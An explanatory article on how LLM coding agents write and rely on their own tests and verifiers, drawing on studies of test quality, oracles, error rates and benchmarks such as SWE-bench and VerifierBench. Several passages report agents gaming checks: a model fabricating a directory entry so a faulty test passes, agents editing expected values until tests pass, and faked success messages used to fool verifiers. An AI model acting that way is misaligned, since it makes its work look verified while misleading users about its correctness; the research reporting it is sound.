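# How language model agents write and use their own evaluation code

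## What it means for an agent to write its own checks

A language model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works in a loop. It chooses an action, runs it with a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. Agents now carry out long pieces of work this way, mostly in software. They also write many small tests, scoring scripts and lists of criteria that no user requested, to decide whether the work so far is right. A check is anything used to judge a step or a result. It is self-written if the agent that did the work, or another copy of its model, wrote it.

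Coding agents often add or change tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of commits by coding agents add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Agents have a practical reason to write tests, because a project's existing tests often miss the new code. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), existing tests run 61.5% of the executable lines that agents change in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. Programmers disagree about how good agents' tests are. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) draws on the published accounts of experienced developers. Willison, Hashimoto and Steinberger all tell their agents to test their work at the end of a task, while Ronacher finds the tests poor but likes the testing infrastructure that agents set up around them.

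### One agent and one small task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, a request to fix failing tests, Claude Code runs the test suite at the start and again at the end.

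Often there is no test suite. Suppose a small company asks an agent to total its payments by month, from a file with lines like `03/04/2026;1,250.00`. The agent looks at the first few lines and plans a function that turns one line into a date and an amount, then another that adds up the amounts for each month. Having written the first function, it writes a check on that step before going on:

```
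def test_parse_line():
    date, amount = parse_line("03/04/2026;1,250.00")
    assert date == (2026, 3, 4)    # year, month, day
    assert amount == 1250.00
```

The agent runs this, and Python stops with an error because it cannot convert text containing a comma into a number. The error message goes into the prompt. The agent changes the function to remove commas and runs the test again. This time the test passes, and the agent moves on to the monthly sums.

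But the company is British, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April. The agent read it as March 4 when it wrote both the function and the test, so the test passes. A date like 17/04/2026 would have crashed the program, because there is no seventeenth month. But the company pays its bills in the first week of the month, so no such date appears, and the agent delivers a table of wrong totals.

Some agents write the tests before the code. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model writes unit tests, then the function, and runs the function against the tests. If the function fails, the model may revise the code or the tests, since either could be wrong. If it passes, the model gets a prompt suggesting that it strengthen the tests, but it can finish instead. Writing the test first would not have protected the payments table, because the agent misread the date before writing either the test or the code.

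### Forms of check and uses of a verdict

The check in the example is a unit test, which is code that runs a piece of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. A verifier is a program or model that takes a candidate solution and returns pass, fail or a score. For the payments task, it might be a script that checks whether the monthly totals in any finished table add up to the sum of all payments in the file. The wrong table in the example would pass this check. A reward function is code that turns what an agent did into a number, which training is meant to increase. In the 2023 system Eureka, GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots. A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a judging model applies one by one. It is used for qualities that code cannot easily measure, such as whether a covering note explains the table clearly.

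The forms mix in practice. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks for agents, uses a rubric to check whether the agent wrote all the tests the task required. It also runs those tests on deliberately broken code to check whether they fail, as they should.

The agent can use a verdict from any of these to repair its work, as it did with the comma. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a version in which the user states a goal and a separate evaluator model examines the work each time the agent tries to stop. The agent has to keep working until it meets the goal or reaches a limit on turns.

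An agent can also use verdicts to choose among candidate programs. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had one model write many programs for the same problem, plus a set of tests, and ran every program on every test. They grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests and scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed. Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, so they beat a lone program that passes four tests and scores 4. The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples from the model and that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. The misread date violates both assumptions, because programs that put the month first agree with one another and with tests that make the same mistake.

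The remaining use is as reward in training, where the verdict changes the model. Mistakes in a check have different effects in each use. In repair, the agent changes correct code if a check wrongly rejects it, and stops too early if a check wrongly accepts faulty code. In choosing among candidates, a bad test that every program fails does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking. In training, the same mistake recurs over many attempts, and the model learns whatever earns the reward.

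Early results, from models long since superseded, were mixed. In 2022 CodeT used self-written tests to raise OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with one answer allowed per problem. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) then put such tests into a loop. GPT-4 wrote a program and up to six tests, ran them, wrote a short reflection on any failure and tried again. Its score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems. The tests explain much of the gap, since 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed their own tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard Rust problems, reflection without any tests lowered the share solved from 60% to 52%. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later pointed out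 that Reflexion evaluated programs with hidden reference tests before repairing them, so its gains do not show what self-written tests can do alone. Outside programming the results were worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models revise their answers with no outside information, and GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier reports of improvement had used the known right answers to decide when to stop revising. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no work in which prompted models succeeded on general tasks with only their own feedback, though self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

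### Where the expected result comes from

Running a program gives an agent external evidence of what the program does, but not of what it should do. In the payments example, running the function showed that it returned the fourth of March, but the expected value in the test came from the agent.

Software testers call the source of the right answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey, traces the term to 1978 and sorts oracles by origin. Some come from a formal specification. Others are derived from documents, an earlier version of the program, or known relations between runs. For instance, shuffling the lines of the payments file should leave every total unchanged. An implicit oracle covers obvious faults such as a crash. It caught the comma, since nobody needs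 to know the right amount to see that a crash is wrong. When all of these fail, a person has to judge. Someone at the company could have settled the order of day and month, as could any document showing where the company was.

The code under test is the worst available oracle, because tests written from it record its present behaviour, bugs included. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) call this a "circularity of error" in *Consistency Meets Verification*. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) had already found that model-written tests across 24 Java repositories tended to record present behaviour, although they still had more potential to detect faults than tests from EvoSuite, an older automatic generator.

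Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a model enforce a fault in the code. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), kept only the faults that each project's own tests missed, and had a model write tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The procedure encourages this outcome, because a test that reveals the fault fails on the faulty code, and the model then had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed. But existing test generators also require tests to pass on the current code, and so does any agent that responds to a failing test by editing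 the expected value. After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code, so whoever fixed the bug would see a test fail.

Agents can still write tests that catch many deliberately introduced faults. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) used mutation testing, which makes many versions of a program, each with a small deliberate fault, and counts how many make a test fail. Claude's tests caught 75% of the faulty versions, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests written by people. But mutation testing treats the current program as correct, so a suite could score very well and still enforce an error such as the fourth of March date.

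The alternative is to take the expected result from a description of the task. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), models that saw only written requirements, and no source code, produced expected results that agreed more with the requirements than with the program under test, which is what a tester wants. However, Taherkhani and colleagues report that, on problems from two recent benchmarks, only 35% to 51% of the tests from one small Google model were valid, and 54% to 73% of those from a larger coding model. Descriptions can also leave some inputs out. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes expected results that come from running code and are perfectly consistent, yet unsafe to rely on because the task description doesn't cover the input. For example, the payments function will return something or crash when it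 meets an empty line, but neither outcome shows what the company wants it to do.

### When checking is easier than solving

Self-written checks are useful because checking work is often far easier than doing it. Finding the factors of a large number can take enormous computation, but multiplying them to check the answer is fast. A unit test can also be easier to write than the function it tests, because it needs the right answer for only one input, which the agent chooses. If a function has to handle every line of a file, the agent can test it on a line whose correct output is obvious.

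The advantage shrinks when working out the expected result takes the same reasoning as the solution. For example, to test a program that finds the shortest route through a maze, the agent has to solve the maze itself, unless the maze is trivial. Chen, Tao and colleagues measured the effect on four models from 2024, each of which wrote ten tests per problem from the description alone. On HumanEval and MBPP, between 77% and 90% of the expected outputs were right, but whole suites were right for only 44% to 59% of the problems. GPT-4o's programs were a better guide to the right answer than its tests on HumanEval, where its programs passed the standard tests 92% of the time on the first try and its test suites were fully correct 59% of the time.

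GPT-4o got about one expected output in ten wrong. If these errors had fallen at random, only about a third of its ten-test suites would have been free of them. The actual figure is well above that, so the errors cluster on particular problems, presumably ones the model misread or could not work through. A model is likely to get its program wrong on those same problems.

### False acceptance and false rejection

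A check can pass work that is wrong (false acceptance) or fail work that is right (false rejection). Barr and colleagues compare a check, or "oracle", with a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle is both, so it is more useful to measure two rates. The true positive rate is the share of right work that a check passes, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong work that it fails.

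Suppose an agent completes 100 steps and gets 80 of them right. A check with a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 90% would accept 56 of the right steps and 2 of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted steps would then be right, compared with 80% without the check. But 24 of the 42 steps it rejects would also be right, and the agent may spoil them by going back to change them.

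Now suppose the check shares 10 of the agent's 20 errors, as the payments test shared the misread date, and always accepts them. It still catches nine of the other 10.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Share of accepted steps that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 56 | 24 | 2 | 18 | 97% |
| Half of the errors shared | 56 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 84% |

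Eleven wrong steps pass instead of two, and accepted work is 84% right, hardly better than with no check. The 24 mistaken rejections remain.

A rejection is also more likely to be correct when more of the work is wrong. If only 40 of the 100 steps were right, the original check, with no shared errors, would reject 66, and 12 of those rejections would be mistaken. Chen, Tao and colleagues found that on the easy problems of HumanEval and MBPP, most of the programs that failed the models' own tests were correct, and repair often made things worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on HumanEval fell from 94.5% to 87.2% after one round of repair in which it saw the details of each failure. On harder competition problems, where a rejected program was more likely to be wrong, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.3% when it was told only that its program had failed. Showing the models the values of variables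 as the program ran, without the test results, brought small gains on most of the benchmarks, both easy and hard. That feedback contains no expected results, so the model cannot be misled by a wrong one.

Shared errors are harder to see from outside than mistaken rejections. In the 100-step example, the check that shares the agent's errors rejects 33 steps instead of 42, so the agent's work looks better. Testing that check on mistakes from another source would still give a true negative rate of 90%, even though the rate is 45% on the agent's own mistakes.

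## Deciding whether a step needs a self-written check

Writing a check takes tokens and time, and a wrong check can lead an agent to break correct work. Models differ widely in how often they write checks, and the number of tests a model writes has so far been a poor predictor of how many problems it solves.

### Test writing on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the project's code and writes a patch, and hidden tests then check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on these issues. In 3,000 of the runs, six models from late 2025 each attempted all 500 issues using mini-SWE-agent, simple software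 that gives a model a command line and little else. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but otherwise leaves decisions about testing to the model.

| Model | Issues solved | Issues with a new test file | Assertions written | Values printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 2,159 | 8,462 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 466 | 1,382 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | not counted | not counted |
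| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 1,527 | 9,758 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 3,115 | 16,885 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 1,529 | 7,709 |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for only 12 issues and still scored within three points of the best model. It also solved more issues than Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote a test file for nearly every issue. These counts exclude short checks typed at the command line and runs of the project's own tests, so GPT-5.2 may have tested its patches in other ways.

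Much of what the models put into test files displayed values without checking them. Printed values outnumbered assertions, which fail if a condition is false, by about five to one. Most of the printed values were function results, intermediate values or parts of objects. Printing may still help an agent learn what unfamiliar code does before repairing it, but the study did not trace whether a printed value changed the agent's next edit. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examines the related problem of tests without real assertions in agents' pull requests.

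Agents ran their test files an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. Hard issues lead to both more testing and more failures, so this difference isn't evidence that testing does harm. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Kimi has a similar weakness, because the two models differ in many ways besides how they test.

The remaining 2,000 runs are closer to an experiment. Chen, Peng and colleagues told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none, then compared each model with its own earlier runs.

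| Model | Instruction | Issues on which it started or stopped writing tests | Issues solved, before and after | Input tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

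The savings for Kimi and DeepSeek and the extra cost for GPT-5.2 are statistically significant, but none of the changes in issues solved is. Some of the money spent on testing is wasted. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run with eight failed attempts to launch one test, and others in which the agent repeated the same tests without changing the patch.

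The experiment does not establish that test files are useless. Kimi's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so it could have solved about 30 fewer issues because tests were forbidden. Each model also attempted each issue only once per instruction. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues that it had previously failed, and the reverse happened for another 27, but some outcomes would have changed on a second attempt even with the same instruction.

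On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. This decline overstates the evidence for testing, because some of it would have happened without any change of instruction. DeepSeek's first runs had succeeded on 63% of the issues with a test file and only 40% of those without, so this group contains a disproportionate number of lucky first runs.

### Newer models and controlled comparisons

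These models are now about a year old. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examined 143,209 runs, including some by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that equally successful agents still differ in their testing habits. They compared 60 pairs of agents whose solve rates differed by at most one percentage point. Every pair differed reliably in the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring or the number of test runs. On the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas*, better models write fewer, more precisely targeted tests.

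An agent's user can't tell from either result whether tests help. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this by keeping the repairing agent the same and changing only the source of its tests. A test-writing agent saw the issue and the faulty code but no patch, and the software accepted its test only if the faulty code failed it. The repairing agent could then revise its patch up to five times but could not alter the test.

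A small Qwen model solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without a test, 57.3% with tests it wrote itself, and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 wrote a test that rejected the faulty code and accepted the correct repair for 87.8% of the issues, compared with 22.2% for Qwen. An average effect near zero, like the one Chen, Peng and colleagues measured, could therefore combine gains from good tests with losses from bad ones.

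*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a gain over a version without tests may come from a clearer target, a choice among more candidates or the chance to revise. These factors could explain the gain with GPT-5.6's tests but not the loss with Qwen's, since the agent had extra attempts there too.

GPT-5.6 also gained from tests written by the same model, rising from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, its score rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although a test taken from the official ones would have raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test bundle covers too little of what a Pro issue requires. In web development, *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) found that every test-first workflow beat the plain agent on 20 tasks with MiniMax M3, but that unreliable test feedback was a problem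 when Qwen3.5 was both developer and tester.

Mistakes do more harm when later work depends on them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten recent agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. The agents couldn't reliably find such mistakes by reviewing code either, since their verdicts on finished implementations were right only 53% of the time.

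Outside information did help. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. However, even when the rejections were accurate, the repairs increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test later failed by 3 to 9 percentage points.

### Why failed tests mislead on easy problems

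The 2025 self-debugging study by Chen, Tao and colleagues explains much of this pattern. In its first repair loop, the model writes a program and a set of tests from the problem description, runs the program and compares the actual outputs with the expected ones. If they all match, it stops. Otherwise it receives either only the verdict that the program failed or the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. It then revises the program and runs the tests again.

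The loop ends when a program passes the generated tests, even if the program is wrong, which happens often. In an experiment in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests failed the hidden evaluation, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. If a program fails the generated tests, the model revises it, which may fix a wrong program but cannot improve a correct one and may break it.

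On an easy set like HumanEval, most rejections were bound to be mistaken. GPT-4o got about 92 of every 100 programs right, but about 41 of every 100 test suites had at least one wrong expected output, which makes a suite reject any correct program. Even if all eight wrong programs came with flawed suites, the other 33 flawed suites would reject correct programs. So at least four out of five rejections must be mistaken, even if the tests catch every wrong program.

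In general, let *p* be the share of right work. Mistaken rejections outnumber correct ones when

*p* × (1 − true positive rate) > (1 − *p*) × true negative rate.

A check that passes 70% of right work and fails 90% of wrong work will reject more right steps than wrong ones once the model gets more than three quarters of its steps right. GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench, and there the checks rejected more wrong solutions than right ones.

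When a check wrongly rejects correct code, giving the model details of the failure makes the mistake more harmful, because the model then has a specific wrong answer to aim for. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which a generated test for a directory-listing program required the directory's own name to appear in the listing. The program was correct but failed the test, so the model, Gemma 4, made it insert a fabricated entry, which satisfied the test and broke the program. Such outcomes were rare. Of the 291 repairs that the system kept, 11 (3.8%) made the code worse according to the outside evaluation.

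In the second loop of the self-debugging study, the model gets no verdict on its program. The software runs the program on a test input and records the variables after each basic block, a stretch of code without branches. The model reads this execution trace alongside the problem description and judges for itself whether the program is correct. This loop produced the small gains already described.

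A trace still depends on the model's understanding of the task. In the payments example, the trace would show the month as 3, and an agent that believed the date was March 4 would see nothing wrong. But working through examples can improve tests when the agent has understood the task. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) had an agent reason about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests, and the share of issues solved rose from 61% to 68%.

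### A decision rule

A self-written check is worthwhile when nothing external can verify the step, the model often gets this kind of step wrong but can work out some answers with confidence, rejecting a correct result would do little damage, and an undetected error would be hard to undo.

An agent should first look for an outside oracle, such as the project's existing tests, because finding one can make the remaining steps unnecessary. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) told a small Qwen model to write tests before code, and the share of existing tests that its patches broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%. When they also gave it a map of the existing tests related to each file, the share fell to 1.82%. A few patches that broke many tests account for much of the difference, and the proportion of patches that broke at least one test stayed at 30% to 33%. Still, a project's own tests contain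 information about what its developers want, and the agent can't supply that information by writing more tests.

How difficult a step is depends on the model. If the model almost always gets the step right, most failures of an ordinary self-written check will be false alarms, and printing a value is an easier way to look for surprises. If the step is so hard that the model cannot work out any expected result, the check will repeat the model's errors. Self-written checks work best between these extremes, on steps where the general solution is difficult but some inputs have obvious answers. Anthropic similarly found that a separate evaluator is worthwhile only near the limit of the model's ability.

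When correct work fails an agent's own test, the damage depends on what the agent does next. An agent that always changes its work to make failing tests pass will eventually fabricate something, such as a directory entry, because a test was wrong. Rereading the task first and checking whether the test or the code is wrong only uses some extra tokens. When changing correct work is risky, as in code that many other parts of a project use, the agent should keep the original version and replace it only on evidence from outside its own tests.

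A step that can be undone needs less checking, provided that someone will notice the error. Agents seldom do. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again. A check therefore fits best just before work becomes hard to undo. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested this timing, though with a verifier that compares possible next actions rather than with self-written tests. Using the verifier only in the closing phase of a task, on 4% of steps, gave a solve rate of 76.6% at 1.29 times the normal cost. Using it on every step gave 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost, and using it on every fifth step gave 75.0%, slightly below the 75.5% without any verifier. The differences in solve rate are small enough to be noise, but using the verifier on every step clearly cost more than using it only in the closing phase.

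These considerations can be put into numbers. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when an agent should pay for an imperfect check before acting on stored information, and the same calculation applies to a finished step. Let *L* be the loss from going ahead with a wrong step and *K* the cost of stopping, for instance to ask a person. A check can improve the decision only if

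*K* / P(wrong after a failure) < *L* < *K* / P(wrong after a pass).

The agent should go ahead below this range even if the check fails, and stop above it even if the check passes. Within the range, the check is worth writing if the loss it is expected to prevent outweighs the effort it takes.

Suppose that 20% of the agent's steps are wrong, that asking the company about its payments takes 10 minutes, and that a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time on both right and wrong work. The check is then useful if a wrong table would waste between about 14 and 370 minutes. It saves the most time when the loss would be 50 minutes, and even then it should take no more than 6.4 minutes to write and run. If the check shares half of the agent's errors, as in the earlier 100-step example, the useful range shrinks to between 19 and 75 minutes, and the limit for writing and running it falls to 2.8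 minutes. A two-hour loss is above that range, so the agent should ask the company which date format it uses, even if its own test has passed.

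## Writing tests and verifiers for the steps of a task

To check a step, an agent must work out which requirements the result has to meet and which choices the task leaves open. Agents are much better at catching wrong results than at accepting correct ones that differ from what they expected, and they can miss this weakness completely when they try out a verifier.

### From a task to a set of conditions

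The agent starts by listing what the task requires. It turns each requirement into a condition that code can evaluate, chooses an input or starting state on which the condition could fail, and writes down the expected outcome before running anything. It also notes what the task leaves open, because a check must not depend on those choices. For the payments table, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Condition | Input | Expected outcome |
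|---|---|---|---|
| Count every payment once | Monthly totals add up to the sum of all amounts | The company's file | The two sums are equal |
| Read large amounts correctly | The comma does not change the value | `1,250.00` | 1250.00 |
| Put each payment in its month | The payment raises the total for the month in its date | A line dated 03/04/2026 | March or April, depending on the date format |

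The task doesn't specify the expected outcome for the last row. An agent that has to write one down has a chance to notice the gap and ask the company. The task also doesn't specify the order of the rows, the file format or how the table names a month. A check that searches for "2026-04" would fail a correct table that says "April".

In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) split test writing among three agents. A planner derives the requirements, a generator writes and runs the tests, and a reviewer compares the tests with the requirements and can add new ones. If a test fails, three different models vote on whether it has exposed a real bug. The system found 154 real bugs, and about one in 13 of its bug reports was a false alarm. However, the planner infers the requirements partly from the function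 under test, so a bug in the function could end up in the requirements.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined this danger in formal specifications, which are conditions precise enough for a proof tool to check. Some specifications wrongly approved faulty code. The faulty code had misled the model in more than half of these cases, and in 82% of them for GPT-5.5. In most of the remaining cases, the conditions were too weak.

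A model can also misread the requirement. Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write examples that should satisfy or violate a written rule in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*. Of the 14 examples that disagreed with the reference answer, 13 were meant to violate the rule. One rule said that users can see ads posted by everyone. In three examples, GPT-5 counted a user who did not see an ad as a violation because it read "can" as "must". Nine more errors came from the rule that a professor cannot teach colleagues, because GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors.

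A condition is too weak if wrong results satisfy it, and too strong if it excludes results that the task allows. In an example from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a weak, a strong and a correct condition for the same program in different attempts. The proof tool accepted the program every time, and only tests with concrete expected results revealed which conditions were wrong.

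### Tests with no expected result

Agents often leave the expected outcome out of their tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* examined 86,156 test-file patches that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Each patch consists of all the changes to one test file in one pull request. A program searched the added lines for assertions and classed 80.2% of the patches as weak.

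A patch counted as weak if it contained no assertion, or only assertions of one of these kinds:

- something exists or is not null
- a condition is true, with no value compared
- the code called a mock, which is a stand-in for another part of the program
- the output matches a saved snapshot

Strong patches compared a value with an expected one, or checked for an error, a type or the presence of an item. Some combined several of these checks.

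The 80.2% overstates the problem. If an agent changes one line in a file full of good assertions, the patch contains no assertion and counts as weak. Newly created files are a fairer measure, and the share of them rated strong ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also wrote 65% of all the pull requests, so the overall figure largely reflects an early version of one agent.

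The categories describe only the form of a test, so a test that counts as strong can still be wrong. The test that expected the fourth of March would count as strong because it compares a value with an expected one. A single true-or-false assertion that the monthly totals match the file would count as weak, although it is a useful check on the payments table. Still, a new test file with no assertions can only catch crashes, and a simple program can flag it. The share of test patches that were strong was 25.6% when the agent was fixing a bug and 18.2% when it was adding a feature.

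### Why a verifier is harder to write than a solution

An agent needs to find only one valid solution to a task, but a verifier for that task has to accept every valid solution, including ones its author never thought of, and reject everything else. Adding conditions makes the verifier reject more incorrect work, but also more correct work. Suppose a verifier has 14 conditions that must all hold, and each wrongly fails 2% of correct work. If these mistakes are independent, the verifier rejects about a quarter of correct work.

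*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents write verifiers for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. The agent gets the same instructions and environment that it would get for solving each task, but it has to write a program that returns pass or fail for any candidate solution. In 95 tasks the candidate is a set of tool calls, such as a request to cancel five restaurant bookings. In 80 it is a series of actions that changes the state of a simulated shop, bank or set of apps, and in the other 47 it is a repair to real software.

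The agent could test its verifier on solutions it made up. Yin and colleagues then froze the verifier and ran it on 4,993 hidden cases whose labels had passed a six-part audit. The 1,566 valid cases consist of a reference solution for each task, 840 copies with cosmetic changes, and 504 solutions that reach the goal in another way. Of the 3,427 invalid cases, 2,629 contain ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value, and 798 are attempts to fool the verifier, for instance by faking a success message.

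The score is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 100. A verifier that passes everything or fails everything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 100. A crash or timeout counts as a wrong answer. All 19 models ran in the same agent software, Pi. The table shows six of them, including the highest and lowest scorers.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score | Attacks accepted |
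|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 | 10.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Averaged over the models, verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions to the tool-call tasks, 40.2% of valid software repairs and 27.7% of valid solutions to the tasks that change a simulated environment. A low rate of accepted attacks can therefore be misleading, because a verifier may also reject most valid solutions. On the simulated-environment tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's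 verifiers accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions.

In detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or invalid. In a separate run of GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, 75 of the 222 verifiers, about a third, rejected everything. The published averages imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones.

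Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its score (+0.5 points in Pi and −1.3 in Claude Code). The agent spent part of the extra effort on exploration. For tasks with a live environment, it could run code there only 20 times before delivering its verifier, whether to explore or to test. In Pi, the number of tasks on which it tried to exceed this limit rose from 4 to 77 out of 127. On 30 of the 32 simulated customer service tasks, it hit the limit before writing any of the verifier.

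The software around the model affected scores more, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, the highest result, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 26.2 in Codex. These programs differ in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the cause of the differences is unclear. Each model wrote only one scored verifier per task in each program, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

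### An allowlist with a missing entry

In one failed run in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra ruined its verifier by adding a sensible precaution. The task was to submit a bank customer's credit-card application and record the reason for closing an account. A valid solution should not make unrelated changes, so the agent gave its verifier an allowlist of the tools a solution could use. The verifier failed any solution that called another tool.

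The list left out a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the task permitted it. The tool appears in the public tool list and only reads data. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set used it. The verifier rejected all nine without running them, for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", meaning a forbidden change to the data.

The agent had tried to test the verifier on a solution that should pass, but the solution failed because the agent had used up its 20 runs and the verifier could no longer replay it in the bank environment. Even a working test would not have exposed the gap, because that solution did not use the dispute lookup. The agent delivered the verifier and admitted in its final message that it had not finished testing.

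The requirement was about the bank's records, but the agent wrote a condition on tool names. Comparing the records before and after a solution would have caught unrelated changes while still letting the solver look things up. In a shop task, another of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers also checked names instead of the actual requirement. It identified office items by searching their names for words such as "keyboard", "chair" and "headset". The order contained headphones, which the search missed, so the verifier counted two office items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions.

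An expected state is also more reliable if the agent has observed it. In a task about exchanging earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code carried out the correct exchange in the simulated shop and used the resulting state in its verifier, which classified all 17 hidden cases correctly. In Pi, the same model wrote out an exchange it had never managed to run, and its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

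### Confirmatory self-testing

Some faulty verifiers had passed the agents' own tests. Yin and colleagues attribute this to confirmatory self-testing, in which an agent tries its verifier only on solutions that share the verifier's assumptions, so the tests don't check those assumptions.

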